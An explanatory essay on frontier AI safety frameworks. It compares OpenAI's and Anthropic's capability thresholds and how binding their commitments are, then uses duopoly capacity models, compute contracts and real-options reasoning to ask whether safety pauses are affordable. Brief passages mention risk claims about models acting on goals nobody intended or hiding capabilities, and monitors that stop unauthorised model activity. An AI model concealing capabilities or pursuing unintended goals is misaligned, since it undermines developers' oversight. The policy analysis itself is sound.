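# Fixed Capability Thresholds versus Flexibility in Frontier AI Safety Policies

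## What does a capability threshold commit an AI developer to?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each of these three publishes a safety framework, its policy for catastrophic risks such as the use of a model to make a biological weapon. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that the developer specifies in advance. When a model reaches one, the developer takes on stated duties.

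Companies write these policies because the most serious risks from AI may not exist yet and may appear quickly. Anthropic (2026) gave this reason when it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). When the company wrote the first version in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Precautions designed for the 2023 models would not have covered much of what later models could do, and the strictest precautions would have burdened early models that could do little harm. Anthropic chose the if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, then we will have safeguard Y in place or hold back". Safeguards are measures against theft, misuse or misbehaviour of a model, such as security controls and output filters.

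METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic issued the first such policy that September. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish such frameworks and to name the point at which a risk would become intolerable. METR counted twelve developers with published policies in 2025. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these documents, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes.

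### From threat scenario to release

Help with biological weapons is a good example because OpenAI and Anthropic have both already activated the safeguards tied to their biology thresholds.

The chain starts with a threat scenario, an account of how the harm would come about. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes two. A model could help people with minimal expertise recreate a known biological threat, or help highly skilled people create a weapon. Either group would still need access to laboratories and materials, a barrier that OpenAI does not regard as absolute.

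Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also have been out of reach with the tools of 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI fixed these conditions in advance, but it judges whether a given scenario meets them and can change its answer, as it did in 2025 when it removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks most closely.

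OpenAI has two capability thresholds for biology. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole cycle of making a biological threat without human intervention. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a similar pair. The lower threshold concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and the upper one concerns a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

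The developers have specified the kind of person, the kind of weapon and the baseline for comparison, but not the amount of help. A commentator objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with the right background, the first reading requires the model to enable one hundred, and the second requires it to enable all of them. Two honest assessors could therefore examine the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

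The test is supposed to settle such disagreements. OpenAI begins with automated tests and sets the critical scores beforehand. The questions cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. OpenAI runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. It still treats the score as a lower bound on what the model can do. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, can then ask for slower work such as laboratory studies or probing by experts. But a score above the critical level does not by itself put a model over the threshold, because that finding also reflects what OpenAI describes as holistic judgement of all the evidence.

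Anthropic went further and gave up prespecified tests. Since October 2024 it has instead relied on an argued case about whether a model has reached a threshold, because a test chosen in advance may miss a new risk or may be triggered well before a model is dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, though the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Researchers are still working on how to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) proposed a method in July 2026 for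 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

Tests also take place at intervals, and models improve between them, so developers need a margin for error. The first RSP defined this margin in terms of "effective compute", which combines computing power with gains in training efficiency. Anthropic was to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after three months of other improvements. It was also to keep a sixfold buffer, so that tests would trigger a warning when a model had one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold. A model just below the warning level could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be short of the threshold by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5.

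This is about as exact as any safety framework has been, but it lasted only around a year. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that it finished one round of tests three days late, and that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer because its methods could not support such a confident prediction. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months and replaced the buffer with informal estimates.

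The remaining margin is mostly about who bears the burden of proof. From October 2024, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough from a threshold, and when it could not, it applied the safeguards. OpenAI did something similar by choice. In *ChatGPT agent*, a safety document for a product that acts on a user's behalf, it treated the product as High in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the product met the definition. Google DeepMind (2025) also reports applying some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold.

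A capability threshold also commits the developer to safeguards. Anthropic groups its safeguards into numbered sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as the numbers rise. At its lower biology threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the third set, ASL-3. This set includes filters at least as robust as a named earlier system, controls on which trusted users may bypass them, rewards for outsiders who find a way around them, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic may replace one measure with another if the result is at least as strong.

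At the upper threshold, Anthropic commits to extending ASL-3-strength protections to a wider range of uses and sharing policy recommendations with governments. It recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry, under which even well-resourced attackers would probably fail to steal or misuse the model, but it declines to commit to meeting that standard alone. It has also stopped listing controls for future models, an approach it found "overly rigid", and now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make.

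OpenAI says safeguards for High biology models must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It gives examples of suitable measures but warns against reading them as a checklist. For Critical models, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI itself has yet to write that standard.

A developer's commitment depends partly on whether the threshold governs training a model, using it internally or releasing it. OpenAI's High threshold in biology requires security controls during development, but requires filters against misuse only before external release. Only the Critical threshold makes development conditional on the full set of safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes these decisions after recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive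 and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the board and has no financial stake in the company.

Both companies' policies also cover what happens if a rival is less careful. OpenAI has an escape clause that lets it lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must also judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to a danger that others already pose, but the board and the Trust must both approve when that argument plays a major role. The original RSP was firmer on this point, because Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It withdrew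 the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026.

### What a threshold can measure

The biology thresholds are based on what a model can do, while a threshold on estimated risk is based on how likely harm is once safeguards are in place. A very capable model with strong protections might therefore pass a risk threshold that a weaker, unprotected model would fail. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a risk-based commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels", though it gave no number for "acceptable".

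Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates what such an estimate involves. The company uses eight claims to assess whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting on goals that nobody intended. One claim is that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities. Risk is the quantity people care about, but it is also the one that depends on the longest chain of judgements, nearly all made by the company under assessment.

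Training compute lies at the other extreme. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can calculate this figure before training begins, and a regulator can check it against records. But compute is only a proxy for danger. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and a compute threshold would miss a model that became dangerous in that way.

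Some AI R&D thresholds, which cover AI that automates or greatly accelerates AI research and development, are based on the speed of progress. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in self-improvement if it brings about a full generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

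Anthropic sets its threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, measured against both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to the research. Progress compounds, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. Both companies' thresholds can also be met by what the models can do. For OpenAI, this means a superhuman research agent, and for Anthropic, models that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost. This second criterion is needed because a speed-up that must last for months before it counts, as OpenAI's must, is confirmed only after the acceleration is well under way. OpenAI itself calls the measure a lagging indicator.

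### How tightly a promise binds

To pre-commit is to fix a future action now, so that changing it later is impossible or carries a penalty. The penalty can be as mild as slight embarrassment or much more severe, so some commitments are more binding than others.

A public goal binds a developer least. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap consists of goals that it explicitly declines to call hard commitments, though it undertakes to report openly on whether it meets them. Such goals can still lead to action. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that would match all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic, which assessed its own result, reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had finished in October, nearly three months early.

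Anthropic can rewrite the commitments it makes in its RSP. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log what changed. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, it issued five versions. Most of the revisions were small, and one gave the Trust more power, but the pace shows how easily the company can amend the policy when it wants to.

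Anthropic must submit its risk report to an external reviewer if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI R&D threshold and the public version omits information that matters to the assessment. The Trust can also demand a review at other times. It must approve the reviewers, who may hold no financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their findings within 30 days. They can embarrass the company publicly but cannot stop a release.

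A legal duty is stronger still, because the developer cannot repeal it, and laws such as California's SB 53 now attach penalties to some failures. Some limits do not depend on anyone keeping a promise. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors the company has built that automatically stop potentially unauthorised activity by its most capable models. OpenAI could switch these monitors off, so they are not an absolute limit. A physical limit comes closest to one, because a developer without enough computing power cannot train a larger model this year, whatever its policy permits.

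A precisely worded rule is not necessarily hard for a developer to escape. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks is fairly precise. A model meets it if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached this level. Eleven days later, it said it was rewriting the framework that contains the threshold, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and a rewrite can tighten a rule as well as loosen it. Still, OpenAI remained free to change the threshold even when a model might have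 reached it.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. This wording leaves a great deal open to interpretation, but developers cannot amend it, and a regulator can impose fines.

The central trade-off is that fixing a threshold early makes it harder for a developer to give in to later pressure, but risks putting the threshold in the wrong place. Anthropic has experienced both. It credits the RSP with pushing it to build better filters against biological misuse, because it had made them a condition of release. The 2023 version also included a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, but a year later Anthropic decided that the abilities it had described did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

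The alternative is flexibility, which means keeping the freedom to choose after learning more. Its purest form is discretion, where a company decides case by case with no rule fixed in advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced as Anthropic's chief executive that the company had voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no threshold required it. Discretion lets a company act when no rule requires it to, but it also lets the company decide next time that a six-week delay is too expensive.

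Economists have studied the trade-off between commitment and flexibility in both factories and central banks. A firm that builds a large plant before it knows demand gives up the chance to adjust, but it may gain if rivals see that it cannot back out. A central bank that promises low inflation will later be tempted to break that promise, but one that binds itself to keep it may be unable to respond to an unforeseen shock.

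## When does committing capacity before demand is known pay off?

In industrial economics, capacity means plant or equipment that limits how much a firm can produce, and investment in it is costly to reverse. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1977 that an established firm can deter potential rivals by building spare capacity early. If rivals notice the spare capacity, they may stay out of the market because the firm could respond to their entry by raising its output and pushing the price down.

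Avinash Dixit asked in 1980 whether a firm that had built a plant early would still use it once a rival had entered. If the firm would earn more by leaving half the plant idle, the rival has little to fear. Early capacity changes a rival's plans only up to the amount the firm would still choose to run after the rival responds.

That amount depends on how much of the cost the firm can no longer recover. Suppose two firms sell an identical product, and price minus unit cost (including the cost of the plant) equals 12 minus their total output. If the firms choose their outputs at the same time, each produces 4. A firm that builds first would rather produce 6, because its rival then does best by producing only 3.

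Once the plant exists, though, the firm compares the price only with costs it can still avoid. Let k be the part of unit cost already sunk into the plant. The firm's best output is now half of (12 + k minus the rival's output), and the rival's is half of (12 minus the first firm's output). Together, these imply that the first firm will produce at most 4 + 2k/3. If k is 0, the firm goes back to producing 4, and building early has achieved nothing. If k is 3, it will produce the full 6, and the rival can work this out in advance.

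### Adding uncertain demand

Uncertain demand makes building early less attractive, because a firm that waits can match its capacity to actual demand. In a 1992 paper on pre-commitment and flexibility, Barbara Spencer and James Brander weighed this benefit of waiting against the advantage of moving first. According to Ruble (2016), *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty*, they found that a firm able to move first should do so when demand is fairly predictable and should wait when demand is volatile enough.

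Asha Sadanand and Venkatraman Sadanand (1996) let firms choose when to enter and linked that choice to firm size. Size matters because a firm gains from committing only through its rival's reaction. A firm too small to affect the price cannot make others cut back, so it would give up its flexibility without gaining anything.

*Fighting over Uncertain Demand* (Dewit and Leahy, 1999) models two rival firms that each decide whether to invest early in capital that lowers production costs or wait, and works out the result at different levels of uncertainty. The same pattern appears in a simpler duopoly where capacity is just output.

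Suppose price minus unit cost is 12 + u − Q, where Q is the firms' total output and u is a shock to demand. The shock averages zero, and its variance, V, is its average squared size. If demand is equally likely to be 5 higher or 5 lower than expected, V is 25. Each firm either commits to a plant before learning u or waits and builds afterwards. The firms see each other's choice of timing before any of them sets a plant size.

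If both firms wait, each learns u and then chooses its best output given the other's. When the firms are alike, both produce the same output q, so q = (12 + u − q)/2, which gives q = 4 + u/3. At a firm's best output, its margin equals its output, so its profit is (4 + u/3)², or 16 + 8u/3 + u²/9. The middle term averages zero and u² averages V, so expected profit is 16 + V/9.

Now suppose one firm commits alone to an output of q₁. Its rival later learns u and produces (12 + u − q₁)/2. The committed firm's margin is also (12 + u − q₁)/2, which averages (12 − q₁)/2. Its expected profit, q₁(12 − q₁)/2, is highest at q₁ = 6, where it earns 18. Uncertainty does not change this expected profit, because the firm sells the same amount whatever the demand, so higher margins when demand is strong offset lower margins when it is weak.

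The rival that waited produces (12 + u − 6)/2, or 3 + u/2. Its profit is the square of that, which averages 9 + V/4, so its average profit is low when demand is steady and rises as demand varies more. For example, if u is equally likely to be +6 or −6, the rival produces 6 in the strong market and earns 36, and produces and earns nothing in the weak one. Its average profit is 18, compared with 9 in a market that never changed.

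If both commit, they fix their plants at the same time, before learning u. Each builds 4, the average margin is 12 − 8 = 4, and each earns 16. The four expected profits for one firm are:

| | Rival commits | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm commits** | 16 | 18 |
| **Firm waits** | 9 + V/4 | 16 + V/9 |

When the rival waits, a firm does better by committing if 18 exceeds 16 + V/9, which means V is below 18. When the rival commits, the firm does better by committing if 16 exceeds 9 + V/4, which means V is below 28. So whatever its rival does, each firm does better by committing when V is below 18 and by waiting when V is above 28. Between 18 and 28, each firm does better by matching its rival, so there are two equilibria, one where both commit and one where both wait. In either, neither firm can gain by changing only its own choice.

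| Shock | V | Waiting while rival waits | Waiting while rival commits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 | 9 | 17 | 11.25 | Both commit |
| ±5 | 25 | 18.78 | 15.25 | Both commit or both wait |
| ±6 | 36 | 20 | 18 | Both wait |

In the first row, both firms commit and earn 16, although each would earn 17 if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither can safely wait, because the other would then commit, earn 18 and leave it with 11.25. The same holds for any V between 0 and 18, with each firm earning V/9 less than if both waited. In the middle range, the firms can avoid this outcome if each trusts the other to wait. Dewit and Leahy regard joint waiting as the natural outcome there because both firms earn more, but a firm that expects its rival to commit should still commit.

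Waiting becomes the safe choice only when demand is quite unpredictable. The cut-off variances of 18 and 28 correspond to typical shocks of about 4.2 and 5.3, or 35% and 44% of the example's starting market size of 12.

The two cut-offs differ because firms fear being left behind. A committed rival builds 6 if the firm waits, but only 4 if the firm also commits. *Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly* (Dewit and Leahy, 2006) calls this defensive investment and illustrates it with two American chemical companies. Du Pont had begun to expand, but plants in its industry took at least four years to build. Before the expansion was complete, its rival Kerr-McGee brought forward its own plans, and Du Pont had to revise its capacity plans.

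### What happens when the assumptions change

The outcome depends on the order of decisions. Suppose that each firm fixes the size of its plant when it commits, as it might when buying a finished factory. If both have committed to 4, either could do better by waiting. Its rival's plant would stay at 4, so it would produce 4 + u/2 and earn 16 + V/4, which is more than 16 whenever demand is uncertain. The firms therefore will not both commit. For any V between 0 and 18, one firm builds 6 and the other waits, and above 18 both wait. Dewit and Leahy likewise find that immediate commitment can produce one leader and one follower, while construction delays lead identical firms to make the same choice. They cite Sony's compact disc plant in the United States as a case of leadership, because Philips decided to build there only after Sony's plant was fully operational.

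The rival must also see the commitment. If the first firm built in secret, the waiting rival would base its output on a guess, and the first firm could not gain by building more than expected. It would settle on 4 and earn 16, less than the 16 + V/9 it could earn by waiting. Similarly, if a firm could sell its plant at full price, k would be zero and the rival would have no reason to cut back, as in Dixit's argument.

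A committed firm in the example always runs its plant at full output, even in a weak market. With shocks of up to 6 in either direction, this is rational only if the sunk part of unit cost is at least 6. *Capacity Commitment Versus Flexibility* (Boyer and Moreaux, working paper 1995, journal version 1997) studies the choice of technology, where the full-output assumption matters. A firm may be able to choose equipment that it can run at different rates, which would let it build early and still adjust. Dewit and Leahy note that firms choosing between technologies do not necessarily have to trade flexibility against commitment.

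Firms can also commit to part of their capacity and add the rest later. Giovanni Maggi analysed this in 1996, and Ruble develops the idea. With the shock of ±6, full commitment earns 18 on average and waiting earns 20. Suppose a firm commits to only 3 while its rival waits, and can add more later at the same cost. In the weak market the rival then produces 1.5, and the firm earns 4.5 instead of the 4 it would have earned by waiting. In the strong market it expands to 6 and earns 36, the same as if it had waited. Its average rises from 20 to 20.25. The gain is small, but it means a firm can benefit from committing to the amount it would want in a bad year, even when demand is highly uncertain. Ruble requires that the market stay viable in the worst case. If the whole industry might shut down, committing to nothing can be best.

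Dewit and Leahy (1999) find that when firms' costs differ, the lower-cost firm still commits at levels of uncertainty that lead its rival to wait. When the cost gap is large, the middle range with two possible outcomes disappears, and the lower-cost firm leads. The model assumes linear demand and risk-neutral, profit-maximising firms to keep the arithmetic simple. With nonlinear demand the cut-offs would move, and risk-averse firms would value flexibility more.

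Boyer, Lasserre and Moreaux (2011), in *A Dynamic Duopoly Investment Game without Commitment under Uncertain Market Expansion*, studied a longer period in which two firms can build many times as the market grows. The firms add large, permanent units of capacity without committing to future investment. While neither has any capacity, the only equilibrium is a race in which one firm builds early to pre-empt the other, possibly so early that it gains nothing from being first. Both firms end up worth the same, and the investment can be earlier and riskier than is best for society.

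After both firms have built, they may postpone their next plants and then build at the same time, without any agreement, because each expects the other to hold back. Higher volatility, faster growth and cheaper capital all make this more likely. In this analysis, no advantage in size is permanent. Ruble considers a leader that can build in small steps while its rival must build all at once. The leader adds just enough capacity to keep its rival undecided about entering, then completes its plant when conditions are right. A firm without rivals would still have to decide when to build, but would have no strategic reason to hurry.

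Joint commitment can benefit customers even when it hurts the firms. In Dewit and Leahy's 1999 analysis, committed firms produce more and sell at lower prices, so society benefits from joint commitment when uncertainty is very low. At somewhat higher uncertainty, both firms still commit even though society would be better off if they waited. This comparison counts only profits and benefits to buyers, not harm to third parties, which is the main concern of an AI safety framework.

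### Compute contracts as capacity

For AI developers, capacity mainly means computing power. Data centres take one to two years to build, so developers have to order capacity well before they know how much customers will use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this a "real dilemma" at a conference in December 2025 and suggested that some companies were taking on too much risk, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reports his reasoning that a company that buys too little loses customers to competitors, while one that buys too much may go bankrupt. He said Anthropic wanted to be confident in its purchases even in a "10th percentile scenario". If he meant unusually weak demand, this approach resembles the partial commitment in Ruble's analysis, where a firm commits to what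 it would want in a bad year.

Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But he said a company that ordered $1 trillion a year of compute on this forecast would go bankrupt even if revenue reached $800 billion. It would also fail if revenue grew only fivefold a year, because after two years revenue would be $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly compute bill.

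If those two growth rates were equally likely, revenue at the end of 2027 would be either $250 billion or $1 trillion, 60% below or above the average of $625 billion. In the duopoly, both firms prefer to wait once the typical shock exceeds 44%. Revenue is only a rough substitute for the demand term in the example, but the comparison suggests that uncertainty alone would favour waiting.

AI developers have reasons to commit anyway. A firm in the duopoly can wait until it learns demand and then build immediately at no extra cost, but an AI developer that waits may go without capacity for a year or two, or find that others have already taken it. Anthropic told investors that it competes for compute with much richer companies, some of which build their own AI models and chips.

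The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, also raised the strategic motive. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would bring much more benefit than $300 billion, Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei agreed there would be some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He later compared the future industry to a Cournot equilibrium, the kind of competition in the worked example, in which a few firms choose quantities and keep some profit.

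Anthropic's own purchase and lease commitments grew quickly, reaching about $895.4 billion by 30 September 2026, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, an article on the company's revised IPO prospectus. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. At that pace the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue, although the payments run until 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it must increase its revenue rapidly to pay for them.

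The best breakdown of how much of this Anthropic could still undo comes from an earlier, confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. In that draft, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that about 80% of this, $414 billion, was either impossible to cancel or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. The $414 billion included $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. If Anthropic spends less than it promised Google, it must pay Google the difference, and similar terms apply to Amazon. Another $161.2 billion was for equipment leases connected with the chipmaker Broadcom, and Anthropic could not cancel these leases unless one side defaulted.

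The 80% share may not apply to the later $895.4 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that published totals are not interchangeable, because they cover different kinds of obligation. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* adds that some agreements are conditional and may end up costing less.

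Some capacity is easy to give up. According to a SpaceX prospectus quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic later expanded its arrangements with SpaceX to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. If the same notice period applies to the expanded deal, leaving would cost around $9.3 billion in fees, a small part of the total.

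Specialised chips are harder to resell. An analyst at the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's chips, which Broadcom produces, would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. In one $63 billion financing deal, Broadcom agreed to cover part of the loss if Anthropic failed to pay and the equipment sold for too little. That guarantee protects the lenders, so it does not make it cheap for Anthropic to leave the deal.

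These contracts fit the economists' definition of capacity quite well. They are large and long-lasting, and Anthropic signs them before it knows demand. Rivals can also see them, since Google is both a supplier to Anthropic and one of its main competitors, and the prospectus made the overall scale public. But Anthropic says it signs them because compute is scarce and will limit its growth. The idea that it also hopes to make competitors build less is an inference from the theory, and competitors may well respond by building more.

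### Do the contracts make a safety pause more expensive?

A developer might need to pause because a model has reached a capability threshold before its safeguards are ready. If the developer has a non-cancelable compute contract, it owes the payments whether it pauses or not, so they are not a cost of pausing. The contract still makes a pause more expensive than it would otherwise be, because the developer can't save money by cutting its compute spending.

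Suppose a pause would lose a developer $4 billion in revenue and leave it with $3 billion of compute that it did not need. The pause would cost $1 billion if the developer could cancel that compute and $4 billion if it could not. In Dixit's argument, a rival believes that a firm will use its plant because leaving it idle saves so little. For the same reason, the firm will find it expensive to hold back later.

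The effect of a pause depends on what the developer pauses. Anthropic treats compute as one shared pool for training, research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the first half of 2026, it spent less than a third of its compute budget on serving customers, and it reported that customers consistently wanted more than it could supply. A pause in training would therefore free capacity that Anthropic could probably sell, and revenue might even rise for a few weeks.

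A delay in releasing a finished model is more likely to hurt. *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to compete. A long training pause would eventually have the same effect, because the company would have nothing new to release. Payments for compute would continue in either case. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, or about $12 billion every six weeks, less whatever Anthropic could cancel.

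Some financing also becomes more expensive if revenue falls short. Anthropic may pay some of its lease costs by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes that can convert into shares. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News. On the full amount, the increase would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. A pause that caused Anthropic to miss those conditions would therefore raise its borrowing costs, although the terms do not mention safety.

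So far the contracts have not prevented a short delay. Anthropic had already signed them when Amodei announced the delay to its next training run in November. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to absorb a brief loss of income. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which criticizes the delay, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% the morning after the announcement. The rise is weak evidence about the delay's cost, because funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day. *Same Song, New Ticker* also objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original training date.

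Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. It did not say that compute contracts would make it less willing to pause. That is an inference, and it is strongest for a long pause that holds back new products after most of the capacity has arrived. A developer could keep such a pause affordable by buying more of its compute on terms like SpaceX's 90-day notice, though suppliers might charge more for those terms or sell the capacity to someone willing to commit for longer.

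## What does real-options reasoning say about irreversible steps?

Option value is the value of being able to delay an irreversible step until more is known. Economists first developed the idea for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices such as whether to develop a wilderness, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. A society that preserves the land can still build there later, but it cannot restore the wilderness after building on it. Comparing average costs and benefits ignores this difference, which makes building look better than it is. Economists later applied the same reasoning to firms and called it real-options analysis, because an opportunity to invest resembles a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price.

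Suppose an AI developer has finished a model and believes it is safe with probability 0.9. Releasing a safe model has a value of 10, and releasing an unsafe one has a value of −50. Releasing now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so it would pass a standard cost-benefit test.

Now suppose one more period of testing would reveal whether the model is safe, so the developer could release a safe model and hold back an unsafe one. If a benefit delayed by one period is worth 0.9 of the same benefit today, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, about twice as much as releasing now.

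Waiting is better only because the developer learns something. If it learned nothing from the tests, it would face the same gamble a period later, worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Learning therefore adds 4.5 and delay subtracts 0.4, so waiting is worth 4.1 more than proceeding now. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares the 1974 analysis with the investment theory in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book. Environmental economists had measured the value of the information, while Dixit and Pindyck measured the value of being able to postpone. Fisher concludes that the approaches are formally equivalent, though in this example the two values are equal only if delay itself does not reduce the gamble's value.

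The step must also be hard to undo. If the developer could withdraw an unsafe model fast enough to keep the loss below 9, releasing now would be better than waiting. The OECD likewise adjusts the usual cost-benefit rule only when uncertainty and irreversibility come with a chance to learn more.

In this example, if p is the probability that the model is safe, releasing now has an expected value of 60p − 50 and waiting has an expected value of 9p. A cost-benefit test that ignores the option to wait allows release once p exceeds 83%. A developer that can test the model first should release immediately only if p exceeds 98%.

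### How far must value exceed cost?

In most real decisions, value changes continuously and the decision-maker can act at any time. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when a firm should pay an unrecoverable cost for a project whose value moves randomly. The firm should invest when the value first reaches b/(b − 1) times the cost, where

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²].

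Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, the typical size of a year's percentage change in value. The payout rate, δ, is the share of the project's value the firm gives up each year by waiting.

The multiple comes from a trade-off between profit and delay. If a project costs I and is worth V today, a plan to invest once its value reaches V* is worth (V* − I) × (V/V*)^b today. The first factor is the eventual profit, and the second discounts it for the wait and for the chance that the value never reaches V*. Raising V* increases both the profit and the delay, and the plan is worth most when V* = bI/(b − 1).

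With interest and payout rates of 4% and volatility of 20%, the exponent b is 2. Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 100 today, so investing now earns nothing. A plan to invest when the value reaches 150 is worth 50 × (100/150)², or about 22. Waiting for 200 is worth 100 × (100/200)² = 25, and waiting for 300 is worth about 22 again. The best trigger is 200, twice the cost. McDonald and Siegel also found that waiting until benefits are twice the costs can be best under reasonable assumptions.

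Higher volatility raises the trigger because a firm that waits can profit from good surprises and decline to invest after bad ones. A higher payout rate lowers the trigger because the firm forgoes more income while it waits.

| Volatility | Trigger at 4% payout rate | Trigger at 10% payout rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 times cost | 1.1 times cost |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 6.3 | 3.1 |

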